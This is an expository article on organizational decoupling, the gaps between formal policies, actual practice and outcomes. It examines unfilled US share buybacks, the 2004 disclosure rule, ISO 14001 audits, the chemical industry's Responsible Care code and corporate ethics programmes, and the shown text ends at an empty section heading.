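# Gaps between what organizations say, do and achieve, and how often they are detected

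## What decoupling is and why organizations do it

Decoupling is a gap between an organization's formal policies and what it does or achieves. A formal policy is a written rule, programme, code or structure that the organization has officially adopted. Researchers distinguish two kinds of decoupling. In policy-practice decoupling, an organization adopts a policy but does not carry it out, or routinely breaks it, as when a hospital's surgeons ignore its hand-washing protocol. In means-ends decoupling, the organization carries out the policy, but this does little to achieve the policy's goal. For example, a company may train every manager in fair hiring and go on hiring much as before. Sociologists and management scholars have documented decoupling in schools, corporations, government agencies and police forces.

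### Why organizations adopt rules they do not follow

The concept of decoupling goes back to *Institutionalized Organizations*, by the Stanford sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977). They questioned the view, which most scholars of the time took from Max Weber, that bureaucratic structure (the organization chart, the departments, the written goals and procedures) had spread because it was the best way to coordinate complicated work. That explanation holds only if people follow the structure, and field studies kept finding that they did not. Employees broke rules, managers left decisions unimplemented, and inspection was often too vague to coordinate anything. If the structure does so little to steer the work, efficiency cannot explain why organizations keep adding to it.

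Meyer and Rowan's explanation is legitimacy, the acceptance of an organization as proper by those whose support it needs, such as regulators, investors and customers. People in modern societies have firm ideas about what a proper organization contains: a personnel department, a safety programme, accounts in the approved form. Meyer and Rowan call these ideas "myths" because people accept them as rational whether or not anyone has checked the results, not because they are false. Having the expected elements makes it easier for an organization to get loans, donations and contracts, while leaving them out exposes it to charges of negligence. In one of their examples, an organization needs No Smoking signs "regardless of their enforcement", because without them it risks a negligence claim or even the closing of the building by the state. Another example is econometric forecasts, which possibly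 nobody reads or believes, but which reassure investors beforehand and let managers show after a failure that their procedures were prudent.

Organizations depend more on legitimacy when outsiders can't easily judge what they produce. Customers and governments can inspect and reject a car, but not a high school graduate. Meyer and Rowan therefore place organizations on a continuum, with producers of easily judged goods at one end and schools, research units and government bureaucracies, whose survival depends on confidence in them, towards the other. An organization's position can change. In their account, American schools once gave fairly specific training that people judged by strict criteria of efficiency, but later offered vaguer services that people judged by certification.

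The structure an organization adopts can interfere with its work, because general rules fit particular cases badly (a mandated curriculum may not suit the pupils in a given class) and rules from different sources contradict one another. Meyer and Rowan consider four responses other than decoupling and find a drawback in each. An organization can refuse the expected structure, but it then loses the support that comes with it. It can follow the rules rigidly and cut itself off from the outside, until its members and customers lose patience. It can admit that its structure does not suit its work, which damages its legitimacy, or promise reform, which concedes that the present arrangements are inadequate. An organization that decouples avoids these drawbacks by keeping the structure, letting the work proceed as circumstances demand, and making sure that nobody compares the two closely.

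Much of the argument depends on that last condition. Managers meet it by delegating difficult work to professionals whom they do not supervise closely, and by stating goals as activities, so that a hospital's goal is to treat patients rather than to cure them. They avoid collecting data on results, and inspection becomes ceremonial. According to Meyer and Rowan, accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government bodies cooperate by accepting credentials at face value, because relying on an organization's category gives them more stability and certainty than inspecting it. Everyone assumes that everyone else is doing their job, which Meyer and Rowan call the logic of confidence and good faith. The assumption is often correct. Committed staff improvise, and the organization may run quite well by methods that aren't in its rulebook.

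The 1977 article is theoretical. It consists of six numbered propositions, illustrations, and suggestions for future studies, including an experiment on whether banks lend more to firms whose plans come with econometric projections. Meyer and Rowan did not measure how many organizations decouple, and they took no position on whether the practice does harm overall. In 1996 the sociologists Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker pointed out that it is hard to see how a structure can keep impressing people once they widely know that it has almost no effect on behaviour. If Meyer and Rowan are right, decoupling lasts only while outsiders don't check what the organization does or don't object to what they find.

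### From policy to practice to outcome

In their review *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations*, Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong (2022) place both gaps in a single sequence from policy to practice to outcome. Policy-practice decoupling is a gap between policy and practice, and means-ends decoupling is a gap between practice and outcome.

In a hypothetical factory, workers injure their hands about twelve times a year while clearing jams from stamping presses. Management adopts a written rule that workers must cut the power and padlock the switch before reaching into a press.

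Suppose nobody follows the rule. Locking a press takes ten minutes, but supervisors want the line running again in two, so workers clear jams with the power on, as they always have. The rule hangs by the door, new employees sign it, and the insurer has a copy. Injuries stay near twelve. This gap between the written rule and what workers do is called policy-practice decoupling. If management wrote the rule mainly to show the insurer, it is also symbolic adoption, which means adopting a policy for how it looks to outsiders, with little or no implementation.

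Now suppose that workers lock every press every time, but injuries stay near twelve a year. The presses are hydraulic, and after the power goes off they hold enough pressure to close on a hand. Management has done what it promised and has the logs to prove it. The gap is now at the second link, between practice and outcome. If the presses lost pressure when the power went off, the same workers following the same rule would have only two or three injuries a year, and policy, practice and outcome would match.

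An auditor who reads only the rulebook and the signatures could not tell these cases apart. Someone with only the injury figures could identify the success, but could not tell whether workers elsewhere had ignored a good rule or followed a useless one. A visitor to the shop floor would notice the ignored rule, but would approve the useless one because workers were following it. Locating the gap requires information about both practice and outcomes, and some reason to believe that the practice caused the outcome, since injuries can fall from twelve to eight in a year by chance.

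Scholars define "ends" differently. In *Decoupling revisited*, Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012) take the end to be the organization's core goal, so recycling or charitable giving counts as means-ends decoupling if it contributes little to that goal. In *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, Haack and Schoeneborn (2014) describe the gap as a failure to reach the goals of the policy itself. A bank whose recycling scheme cuts its waste has a gap in the first sense but not in the second. The second sense, which matches the definition at the start, is easier to test because managers usually state what a policy is for.

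### How monitoring moves the gap

In Meyer and Rowan's account, organizations could adopt a policy without following it because outsiders avoided looking closely. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that outsiders now look much more closely. Demands for accountability and transparency have grown, management science has spread, and organizations must answer for more things, from the natural environment to employee morale. Under this pressure, organizations bring their practices into line with their policies.

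An organization can carry out a practice without achieving its purpose, and the results are often much harder to observe than the practice. An insurer that begins to demand lockout logs from the factory will probably get lockouts but may not get fewer injuries. Monitoring therefore pushes organizations from a gap between policy and practice towards a gap between practice and results, known as means-ends decoupling. Bromley and Powell conclude that this second gap has become the more prevalent and consequential of the two.

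They predict three costs, all of which come from the effort to monitor and evaluate work whose connection to results is obscure:

- Internal structures grow more complex. An early sign of this, in a passage by the accounting scholar Michael Power that Bromley and colleagues quote, is the appearance of audit committees, internal auditors and audit officers whose job is to manage the external audit.
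- Organizations remain in a state of perpetual reform. One plausible reason is that where nobody can show that the present method works, somebody can always make a case for replacing it.
- Resources go to things other than the core goals. In the factory, the hours that staff spend on lockout logs are hours in which nobody is finding out why the presses still close.

The mechanism is believable, but the claim about prevalence (the share of organizations that have a given gap, whether or not anyone has found it) is harder to accept as it stands. Bromley and Powell based it on a critical review of existing research, and according to Jabbouri and colleagues, the early research dealt mainly with policy-practice gaps. Westphal and Zajac's *Explaining institutional decoupling*, for example, examines share buyback programs that some large US corporations formally adopted but left largely symbolic.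 Research concentrated on one kind of gap can't show which kind is more common. Researchers have since tested parts of the means-ends thesis, and some now apply the concept to corporate social responsibility, as in *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024).

Haack and Schoeneborn object to the concept of means-ends decoupling. They see a gap between means and ends as simple ineffectiveness, and argue that calling it decoupling confuses two different problems. A firm that doesn't carry out its policy has a legitimacy problem, because outsiders who discover the gap will punish it, whereas a firm whose policy doesn't work has chosen the wrong tool and needs a technical fix. They also doubt that goals stay the same long enough for anyone to measure a gap against them. People set goals partly according to the means they have, and on questions such as child labour or deforestation the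 parties keep renegotiating what they are trying to achieve.

They seem to be right about the remedy, since the factory with the hydraulic presses needs a pressure-release valve and more inspectors would not help. But the objection leaves out that, with both gaps, the organization can keep getting approval for its policy while the goal remains unmet, and will do so for as long as its audience checks the wrong link between policy and outcome.

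Haack and Schoeneborn add that decoupling may be temporary. When managers answer criticism by publicly promising to close a gap, critics may hold them to the promise, and the organization may gradually start to follow a policy it had adopted only on paper. Any such move of practice into line with policy is called recoupling. Haack and Schoeneborn's reply contains no new data, but its argument draws on earlier studies of how corporate commitments develop. If they are right, an observer who visits once cannot distinguish a permanently empty policy from one in its first years.

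### Fraud, greenwashing and honest failure

Decoupling is a relation between a policy, a practice and an outcome, and implies nothing about anyone's intentions. Fraud, by contrast, roughly means knowingly deceiving someone to gain money or some other advantage. The factory's managers do not commit fraud merely by having a rule that nobody follows, although they may be breaking safety law if the law requires the lockouts themselves. If a supervisor fills in logs for lockouts that never took place, and the firm uses those logs to get a lower premium, that looks much more like fraud. Meyer and Rowan wrote that the confidence and good faith that ceremony produces are "in no way fraudulent", since this may be the most reasonable way to get people's best efforts under rules that do not fit the work. That fairly describes a conscientious teacher working around a bad curriculum, but not a supervisor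 who invents logs.

Greenwashing means making misleading claims about environmental performance. It overlaps with decoupling when a company publicizes an environmental policy that it does not carry out. But a company can also greenwash without a formal policy, for example through a misleading label on a bottle, or decouple by neglecting an environmental policy it has never advertised.

Honest failure is the hardest to distinguish from means-ends decoupling, and at first there may be no difference. Managers who enforce the lockout rule in good faith but see no fall in injuries have failed honestly, and they also have a means-ends gap. If they read the injury figures, call in an engineer and change the rule, the gap closes and few people would call it decoupling. The term fits when the rule stays unchanged for years because the insurer is satisfied with the logs.

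Intentions vary even among organizations in similar positions. In *Faking it or muddling through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. Firms under identical pressures decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. When parts of a firm worked out their responses without coordinating across the company, the decoupling could be intentional or "emergent", meaning unplanned. Organizations can also decouple because they lack the capacity to carry out a policy. Bromley and colleagues interviewed the leaders of 200 charities in the San Francisco Bay Area, about half of them with annual budgets below $200,000, and found that 93 had a strategic plan or were writing their first. Funders often require such a plan as a condition of a grant, but some non-profits lack the skills to carry one out. The resulting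 policy-practice gap probably involves no deception.

These differences affect whether anyone looks for the gap. Victims of fraud can press claims, and prosecutors can investigate. Usually no agency is responsible for finding a lawful gap between a company's hiring policy and its actual hiring, and if the gap arose by accident, there may be no insider who knows enough to report it. A hospital that avoids finding out how many of its patients recover, one of Meyer and Rowan's examples, may not appear in any count of prosecutions or fines.

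## Announcing a policy and not carrying it out

Share buybacks in the United States are an unusually well-measured case of policy-practice decoupling, because researchers can compare the number of shares a company promises to buy back with the number it actually buys.

In a buyback, a company buys its own shares from investors. Its board approves a written programme, which typically gives the reasons for the purchase, the source of the money and the maximum number of shares, and the company releases parts of it to the press. The programme sets no dates for the purchases, and the company is free to buy fewer shares than the maximum, or none. Programmes cover 6 or 7% of a company's shares on average. A company with 100 million shares might therefore announce that it will buy up to seven million, receive favourable press coverage, and then buy none.

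### Pressure, announcement and reward

During the 1980s, pension funds and other large investors increasingly complained that the managers of US corporations did not answer to shareholders. Buybacks looked like a remedy, since managers can't spend cash on perks or bad acquisitions once shareholders have it. Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, followed 412 large and medium-sized US firms. These firms adopted 544 buyback programmes between September 1986 and December 1990, compared with 148 in the previous five years.

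Managers had reasons to announce a buyback without buying the shares. Buying them would have used up spare cash that managers could spend on expanding the company, and people who run larger companies tend to earn more and have higher standing. Announcing a buyback addressed the investors' complaint and could also head off demands that managers liked even less, such as a stronger board or a new chief executive.

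Share prices rose by about 3% on average around a buyback announcement, according to research reviewed by the Harvard law student Michael Simkovic in *The Effect of Enhanced Disclosure on Open Market Stock Repurchases*. Two things may explain why investors did not wait to see some purchases. Westphal and Zajac point out that none of the many studies finance scholars had published on the price rise considered the possibility that firms might not buy. A lone sceptic also gains little, because next week's share price depends on how other investors respond, and they had responded well to earlier buybacks.

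Research on executive pay has measured more directly how much firms gain from announcing a policy they don't use. Westphal and Zajac (1998), in *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, examined long-term incentive plans, which pay top managers in shares or cash if the company meets performance targets over several years. The 408 firms in their sample adopted 197 such plans between 1985 and 1991, but in 102 cases the firm never granted the chief executive anything under the plan. Over the two days ending on the day firms mailed the announcement, shares gained 2.13% more than market movements would predict at firms that didn't use their plans, and 1.85% more at firms that did. Both groups still had a significant gain about a year later.

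The wording of the announcement made more difference than whether the firm used the plan. Some firms explained that the plan would tie the chief executive's interests to those of shareholders. Among firms with unused plans, those that gave this explanation gained 2.83% over the two days, compared with 1.37% for those that did not.

Companies usually announce a new plan and its first grants in the same document, so a shareholder who read these firms' documents closely could see that they had made no grants, though not that they never would. The unused plans also gave managers some protection from reform. Investors wanted companies to stop letting the chief executive chair the board, since the board is supposed to supervise the chief executive. The odds of making this change were less than half as high for firms that had adopted an unused plan within the past three years as for firms without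 a plan.

It is less clear whether investors learn from experience. Jagannathan and Stephens, in a 2003 article that Simkovic cites, found that prices rose by an average of 3.4% on a firm's first buyback announcement in five years, 2% on the second and 1.1% on the third. But Westphal and Zajac report that the market's reaction to buyback announcements did not weaken as evidence accumulated that firms were leaving programmes unfilled. Both findings could be right. A firm can't credibly claim every year that its shares are undervalued, so investors may have discounted a repeated message without checking whether the firm had kept its earlier promise.

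### Which firms left their programmes unfilled

All large US firms faced roughly the same pressure in these years, and some did buy the shares. To explain why firms differed, Westphal and Zajac divided the number of shares a firm bought in each of the five years after it adopted a programme by the number it could still buy under the programme. The average was 9% a year, which does not show how many firms bought nothing.

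Their main explanation is the chief executive's power over the board. They combined four indicators of it:

- how long the chief executive had served compared with the directors
- what portion of the directors had joined after the chief executive, and so probably owed him or her their seats
- whether the chief executive also chaired the board
- how much of the company's stock the directors owned, since owners have votes and a reason to use them

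Firms with more powerful chief executives bought fewer shares. This fits the idea that a board would insist on the purchases only if it were independent.

A director who sits on two boards can also tell one company what the other got away with. Firms bought back less stock when they shared a director with companies that had not completed their own buybacks, or were linked to such companies indirectly through the board of a bank or other financial institution. Direct links to companies with unused incentive plans had a similar effect. Directors seem to have learned from one policy that a company could announce a plan without carrying it out, and that they could do the same with other policies.

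A firm's own history was a less consistent predictor. Firms that had left an incentive plan unused later bought back fewer shares in all four versions of the statistical model. A record of not completing announced buybacks was significant by itself in only one version, though its effect was stronger where the chief executive was powerful. Westphal and Zajac suggest that some firms hesitate to repeat a tactic because repetition makes it easier to notice.

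The effects are small. Firms whose chief executive was one standard deviation more powerful than average, or more powerful than roughly five in six of the others, bought about 0.4 percentage points less per year, against an average of 9%. The raw association was about 3 points, so the estimate depends a good deal on what the model adjusts for. The model predicts a difference of about 2 points between a firm that shares directors only with companies that completed their buybacks and one that shares directors only with companies that bought nothing. The predicted difference is about 3.6 points if both firms have a chief executive one standard deviation more powerful than average. Board politics affected how much firms bought, but explains little of why the average firm bought so few of the shares it could have bought.

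The data do not favour the obvious innocent explanation, that firms lacked the money. Firms with more cash flow per share bought slightly less, as one would expect if managers were holding on to cash. Some firms may also have dropped their purchases because of a lawsuit or a price war, but Westphal and Zajac reply that such events could produce the pattern only if they happened more often to firms with powerful chief executives. Their case is weaker for the links between boards, because companies do not choose directors at random, and similar companies may share directors and also have similar reasons for not buying. The adjustment for industry removes only part of that problem.

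In two of the four versions of the model, firms with more institutional investors among their owners bought back significantly fewer shares, even though these investors were the ones who had demanded accountability. Westphal and Zajac suggest that large holders are easier to satisfy with a document because they cannot easily sell, are committed to the companies they own, and take an interest in the formal signs of good governance.

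### How many programmes stayed empty

Simkovic collects earlier estimates of how many firms fail to complete the share buybacks they announce. Stephens and Weisbach, who studied programmes announced between 1981 and 1990, estimated that within three years 43% of firms had bought fewer shares than they announced, and 10% had bought less than 5% of the announced number. Bhattacharya and Dittmar, in a 2004 working paper on 2,297 firms that announced buybacks between 1985 and 1995, put the proportion that bought nothing within four years at up to 27%. For 18% of the firms, the records cover all four years and show no purchases. The other 9% dropped out of the financial database before buying anything, perhaps because they were taken over or failed. Some of them might have bought shares later, so a range of 18 to 27% is safer.

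Both studies excluded announcements from the last quarter of 1987 as untypical because they followed that October's stock market crash. According to an article by Kracher and Johnson that Simkovic cites, many companies announced large buybacks after the crash and then assured credit rating agencies that they did not intend to carry them out. Excluding that quarter makes sense for a study of ordinary buybacks, but it probably also removes some of the decade's least sincere announcements from the count.

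The finance professor David Ikenberry reached a milder conclusion after he, Konan Chan, Immoo Lee and Yanzhi Wang studied more than 7,600 programmes announced between 1980 and 2000. In *Some stock repurchase plans just empty promises* (2009), a University of Illinois news release, he calls the vast majority of programmes "solid and well intentioned" and phantom programmes rare. The suspicious cases were companies that had used aggressive accounting to lift reported earnings but whose share price had fallen anyway. They bought fewer shares than healthy companies did.

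This conflicts with the 27% figure less than it seems to, because Bhattacharya and Dittmar counted firms that bought nothing, whatever the reason, while Ikenberry and colleagues were looking for firms that had probably meant to mislead. A company may announce a buyback because its shares are cheap and lose interest when the price rises. Announcements usually state that purchases will depend on market conditions, so such a company has arguably broken no promise. The share of buybacks that were symbolic from the start must be lower than the share that led to no purchases, but nobody has shown how much lower. Ikenberry says that "there can be no smoking gun" with the available tools, and the release gives no percentage for "rare".

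### When firms had to report their purchases

Until 2004, US companies that announced a share buyback did not have to disclose whether they had bought any shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, changed the rule partly because studies had shown that some companies announced buybacks and bought little or nothing. From January 2004, companies had to state in each quarterly report how many shares they had bought in each month, the average price, and how much they could still buy under the programme.

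Simkovic followed 365 programmes announced in 2004, the first year of the rule, using the companies' own reports of their purchases. After 20 months, the average programme was 80.3% complete, compared with 62.6% for programmes announced between 1981 and 1990, according to Stephens and Weisbach's figures. Most of the difference had appeared within four months of the announcement, when the averages were 40.7% and 23.2%, and it hardly changed after that. This timing fits an effect of the rule, because companies that will soon have to publish their purchases might well start buying sooner.

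This still compares two groups of companies more than a decade apart, with no group that escaped the rule, and the two sets of figures come from different kinds of data. Stephens and Weisbach had no reports of purchases, so they inferred them from monthly falls in the number of shares outstanding. If a company bought 100,000 shares in a month and issued 40,000 to employees exercising stock options, this method would record 60,000. Their figure is therefore too low by an unknown amount, and some of the apparent improvement reflects better measurement. They also found their programmes through the *Wall Street Journal*, whereas Simkovic used a commercial database that includes smaller companies.

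Missing reports also weaken the result. Simkovic dropped 91 of his initial 510 announcements because the company's filings were unavailable or did not contain the required disclosures. Companies that bought back no shares may be the most likely to omit the disclosures. If all 91 bought none, average completion in 2004 would fall to about 64%, and almost all of the improvement would disappear. That case is probably far too extreme, but the result still depends on companies that Simkovic could not observe.

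Simkovic has a good reply to some of these criticisms. Bhattacharya and Dittmar used the same database as he did, covered later years than Stephens and Weisbach, and estimated purchases by a method that tends to overstate them, yet they found even lower completion and a downward trend. The choice of data therefore probably doesn't explain the whole difference. But this reply doesn't rule out the effects of the many other changes between 1995 and 2004, including a 2003 tax cut that reduced the advantage of buybacks over dividends.

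Completion rates can also rise without companies buying any more shares, if those that never meant to buy stop making announcements. Unlike an increase in purchases, this would not give shareholders more cash. Westphal and Zajac cite about 100 new programmes a month in the two years before they wrote, while Simkovic's search found 510 announcements in the whole of 2004. The drop is consistent with fewer empty announcements but only suggestive, because the two counts may not cover the same kinds of buyback and market conditions differed.

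The disclosure rule probably made buyback announcements more reliable, but the difference of nearly 18 points is not a trustworthy estimate of how much. It is also unclear why the rule worked, since companies report their buybacks only after the fact and don't have to complete a programme. Simkovic compares the rule to making poker players show their cards after each hand, since they can still bluff but the other players will remember it.

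### Deliberate gaps and unplanned ones

Most of this research assumes that somebody chose not to follow through. Westphal and Zajac infer the motive from the finding that firms bought back less of their stock where the chief executive had something to protect and the power to protect it. Share counts alone cannot confirm the motive, because a company that never intended to buy leaves the same record as one that changed its mind after three months.

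In interviews about corporate social responsibility at multinational corporations, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen found that whether a gap between policy and practice was deliberate depended on the firm's situation. Where outsiders knew much less than managers about what the firm was doing, managers failed to carry out policies on purpose when they thought it served their interests, which the researchers call "faking it". Where outsiders made conflicting demands, the gap was unplanned, and the outcome of this "muddling through" depended on how far managers agreed about what was happening outside the firm.

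Buybacks before 2004 fit the description of faking it fairly well, because the company knew how many shares it had bought and investors mostly did not. The announcements of 1987 are harder to classify. Shareholders wanted companies to pay out cash, while the rating agencies, which judge whether a company can repay its debts, had reason to want them to keep it. Companies that promised shareholders the cash and promised the agencies they would keep it faced conflicting demands, but they were not muddling through. Conflicting demands and hidden information can occur together, and then the conflict may simply give managers another reason to deceive.

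The assurances to the rating agencies are also better evidence of intent than any of the regressions, because they record what managers planned at the time. Such evidence is scarce. Researchers usually know only that a policy existed and that practice did not match it.

The cause of a gap also affects what a remedy can do. Having to report purchases every quarter puts pressure on a company that could buy shares but would rather not. If the gap exists because a dozen departments have each read the policy differently, publishing figures may reveal this, but someone inside the company still has to get the departments to agree.

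### Gaps that close from within

Under the disclosure rule, the pressure for recoupling came from outside. Two ethnographic studies describe how recoupling can also begin with a change of staff.

In *From Ritual to Reality* (2010), András Tilcsik studied a government agency in a post-communist country that had formally adopted a new budgeting procedure while its senior officials kept allocating money at their own discretion. To keep up appearances, the officials hired people who could operate the procedure, and these people believed in it. Hiring them created the conditions for recoupling policy and practice, because the agency began to follow the procedure in earnest as these employees gained in number and influence.

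In *The Myth Incarnate* (2010), the sociologist Tim Hallett described an urban elementary school in the United States where teachers had long run their classrooms with little interference, whatever the official accountability standards. When a new principal began to enforce the standards, the teachers lost their settled understanding of what their work was and how to do it, which Hallett calls "epistemic distress", and they fought back. Bringing practice closer to policy left the school in turmoil. Meyer and Rowan's theory would roughly predict this, since on their account the gap between policy and practice had protected the work from rules that did not suit it.

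Each study follows a single organization, so neither can show how often gaps close in this way. But both complicate the finding that firms that leave one policy unused tend to do the same with the next. The difference may depend on who gains influence after the policy is adopted. In the agency, people who wanted the procedure to work gained influence. In many of the companies that Westphal and Zajac studied, the chief executive already had influence over the board and had reasons not to complete the buyback.

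### Practice without a policy

Some organizations do the opposite and avoid adopting a formal policy on something they do regularly. In *Decoupling in a Different Way*, Desai (2026) examines this in a nationwide panel of US law enforcement agencies and their use of community policing, in which officers work with residents on crime and disorder.

The usual theory of decoupling assumes that outsiders cannot see what an organization does, but residents can see whether officers walk the neighbourhood and attend meetings. Desai argues that when a practice is this visible, a written policy protects the organization less and causes it more trouble, because it raises expectations and makes the practice harder to change or abandon. An agency that expects to need to change or abandon the practice will therefore carry it out without committing to it in writing.

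He predicted that agencies would be more likely to have formal policies the more they practised community policing, but that this link would be weaker where an agency faced competing pressures and needed flexibility. The data supported both predictions, but not the further idea that powerful outside groups could push agencies to adopt policies more aggressively as the practice became common. As with buybacks, the motive is an inference. A police chief under pressure from several sides may be avoiding a commitment, or may have been unable to get the parties to agree on a text.

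Police agencies and companies with unfilled buybacks may both be responding to how much outsiders can see. When investors could see buyback announcements but not purchases, some companies announced buybacks and did not buy the shares. Some police agencies follow a practice that residents can see but withhold the policy behind it. If that is right, the 2004 disclosure rule should have led companies to make fewer or vaguer buyback announcements, as well as any other changes. They could be vague because they did not have to state a target or an end date. An investigator who compares policies with practices would find no gap at a company that had stopped making promises.

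## Codes and certificates that leave daily work unchanged

Companies also adopt policies written by others, such as international standards and the codes of their trade associations. Some of these schemes require an outside audit, whereas companies could announce a buyback without one. An audit makes it harder for a company to keep a policy it doesn't follow, but how much harder depends on what the auditor checks and when.

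### What an ISO 14001 certificate attests

ISO 14001 is an environmental management standard launched by the International Organization for Standardization in 1996. According to Ferron Vilchez (2016), more than 320,000 organizations have certified under it. To be certified, a site must write an environmental policy, work out how its activities affect the environment, set targets, assign responsibilities, train staff and keep records. It then hires a certification firm, whose auditors check that these procedures exist and that the records support them.

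The certificate therefore shows that the site has a documented system, but not that its emissions are low or falling, because the standard sets no emission limits and each site chooses its own targets. Two paint factories of the same size can both hold the certificate while one releases ten times as much solvent as the other. Trellis' *ISO 14001 certification still relevant*, a trade press article, makes the same point about performance but adds that the certificate takes real work to get and keep.

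Auditors typically visit about once a year, on a date agreed with the site. A metal-plating plant, for example, might have a procedure to test its waste water every Monday. For most of the year, the technician tests only when there is time. Six weeks before the audit, the environmental manager makes sure the tests happen weekly, updates the training records and tells staff what the auditor is likely to ask. The auditor looks at recent logs, talks to the technician, notes a minor fault and renews the certificate. By summer, the technician is skipping Mondays again. Nobody has forged anything, and what the auditor saw was accurate for the two days of the visit. An auditor who asked for all 52 weekly results would notice the missing ones, but could not check work that leaves no record.

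In case studies of nine certified Canadian organizations, Boiral's *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (2007) found that adopting the standard tended to lead to what he calls ceremonial behaviour, meant to make the organization appear to conform. The case studies can show how this happens but not how often, and without uncertified sites for comparison, they can't show whether certification made any difference to pollution.

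*Why do standardized ISO 14001 environmental management systems lead to heterogeneous environmental outcomes?* surveyed all US certificate holders and found that facilities differed greatly in how they carried out the standard, and that these differences affected its environmental results. Aravind and Christmann (2011) compared certified facilities with uncertified ones and found no significant difference in environmental performance overall. Certified facilities that had implemented the standard well did better than uncertified ones, but those that had implemented it poorly did not.

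Customers see only the certificate, which looks the same whether or not a plant follows the standard carefully. Plants that do follow it carefully pollute less, but the standard may not be the cause, since well-run plants may pollute less for other reasons.

### Responsible Care, a code without penalties

The main trade association of the US chemical industry, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a code called Responsible Care in the late 1980s and made it a condition of membership. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. People who did not live near a plant did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so accidents at careless companies also hurt careful ones.

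The code contained more than 100 management practices but no required results, according to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000). Companies had to keep reducing waste and releases, but the code did not specify by how much, and a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress in an annual report signed by the chief executive, and no outsider had to verify it. By the time of the study, the association had not expelled any member for falling short. A member of its board described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law limits the penalties that competitors can agree to impose on one another.

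King and Lenox could test the programme because US manufacturers above a certain size must report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government, whether or not they are members. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. The sample included 130 member firms in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and members owned about a third of the facilities.

King and Lenox divided the pounds of each chemical emitted by the amount a plant can spill before it has to report an accident, so that food colouring would not count as much as chlorine gas. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so one pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit in each year and each branch of the industry. A plant's score was the difference between its actual and expected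 emissions, and a firm's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by size.

Members polluted more than the rest of the industry from the start. In 1990, a firm was more likely to belong if it emitted more than similar firms, worked in a more polluting branch of the industry, was large or had a well-known name. King and Lenox suggest that membership gave these firms a kind of insurance, since after an accident they could say they had followed accepted practice.

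In the simpler statistical models, members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was not significant in a stricter model that compares each firm or plant only with itself over time. But that model's estimate depends only on firms that joined or left during the period, and most members did neither. King and Lenox are fairly confident that the programme did not speed up its members' improvement, but less sure whether it slowed them down.

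The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so members could point to large reductions. Only the comparison with non-members suggests that the code contributed little to them. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before but members did not, possibly because outside scrutiny shifted to companies that had not joined.

Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, which would have made them look dirtier in 1990 and given them less real room to improve. The models explain little of the variation between firms, partly because a plant's emissions can stay flat for years and then drop sharply when it installs new equipment.

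### What outside certification changed

From 2005, the association required members to get certified by outside auditors. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King presents the reform as a response to his research with Lenox. The trade magazine Quality Digest gives other reasons: progress had levelled off in some areas, outsiders who gave the programme little credit were calling for independent oversight, and the law had caught up with most of the programme. The share of the programme that went beyond regulations fell from 87% in 1988 to 25% in 2002.

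King is optimistic about the results. He cites a 2005 article he wrote with Lenox and Ann Terlaak, which found that participants had become more likely to have environmental management systems that were reducing their generation of toxic chemicals. But certification became mandatory only that year, so the article can hardly have measured the effect of that requirement.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* uses data on 821 chemical plants from 1996 to 2010 to compare plants in a voluntary programme with other plants, before and after the programme introduced third-party certification. It adjusts for the fact that companies choose whether to join. On average, certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. The study could have missed a small effect, but the result is evidence against the idea that an outside audit is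 enough to make a weak code work. One plausible reason is that the auditors were checking management procedures, which a plant can have in order without emitting any less.

### Ethics programmes with little behind them

Misconduct inside companies is harder to study than pollution because no public register records it. Researchers have mostly counted what companies put in place to prevent it. For *Corporate Ethics Practices in the Mid-1990s*, first published in 1999, Weaver, Treviño and Cochran (2013) sent questionnaires to 990 of the largest US industrial and service corporations in late 1994 and got 254 back.

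Of these firms, 98% addressed ethics in some formal document, and most had a separate code of conduct. Nearly all had employees sign for the code at least once, but fewer than half did so every year. Among firms that had adopted a policy before 1993, 19% had not revised it in ten years. Just over half of all firms had a single officer in charge of ethics, but in 54% of those firms the officer spent no more than a tenth of their time on it. About half of the firms never asked outsiders to help evaluate the programme.

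Newswise's *How serious is big business about ethics*, a press release about the survey, adds that only 19 firms had an officer who spent more than 90% of their time on ethics. Just over half of the firms had a telephone line for questions and complaints, and a quarter of these lines received at most one call a month per 10,000 employees. Few calls may mean that employees have little to report, or that they don't trust the line.

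The survey cannot support the release's conclusion that most companies with formal programmes are only "going through the motions". Weaver and colleagues did not measure how employees behaved or whether the programmes worked, and they point out that a firm may put its code into practice through its existing departments or its executives' example. The survey does show that almost all the companies had the cheap parts of an ethics programme, while fewer had the expensive parts. Either symbolic adoption or a tight budget would produce this pattern. The true figures for large companies were probably somewhat worse, because the firms that replied were larger on average than those that did not, and larger firms can more easily afford formal programmes.

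The source of pressure for an ethics programme seems to affect what kind of programme a firm builds. *Integrated and decoupled corporate social performance* (1999) found that outside pressure encouraged ethics practices that a firm could easily keep separate from its daily work, while top managers' commitment encouraged both these and practices that became part of that work. A companion study, *Corporate ethics programs as control systems* (1999), found that outside factors had more influence on a programme's scope, while management's commitment had more influence on how it tried to control behaviour.

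The timing of many codes is consistent with this. Adoptions rose in 1993 and 1994, and Weaver and colleagues suggest that the federal sentencing guidelines of 1991 caused the rise. Under these guidelines, a convicted company can get a lower fine if it has an effective ethics programme. A company that wants the lower fine needs a code, an officer and a training record that it can show to a court.

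### Sites that did improve

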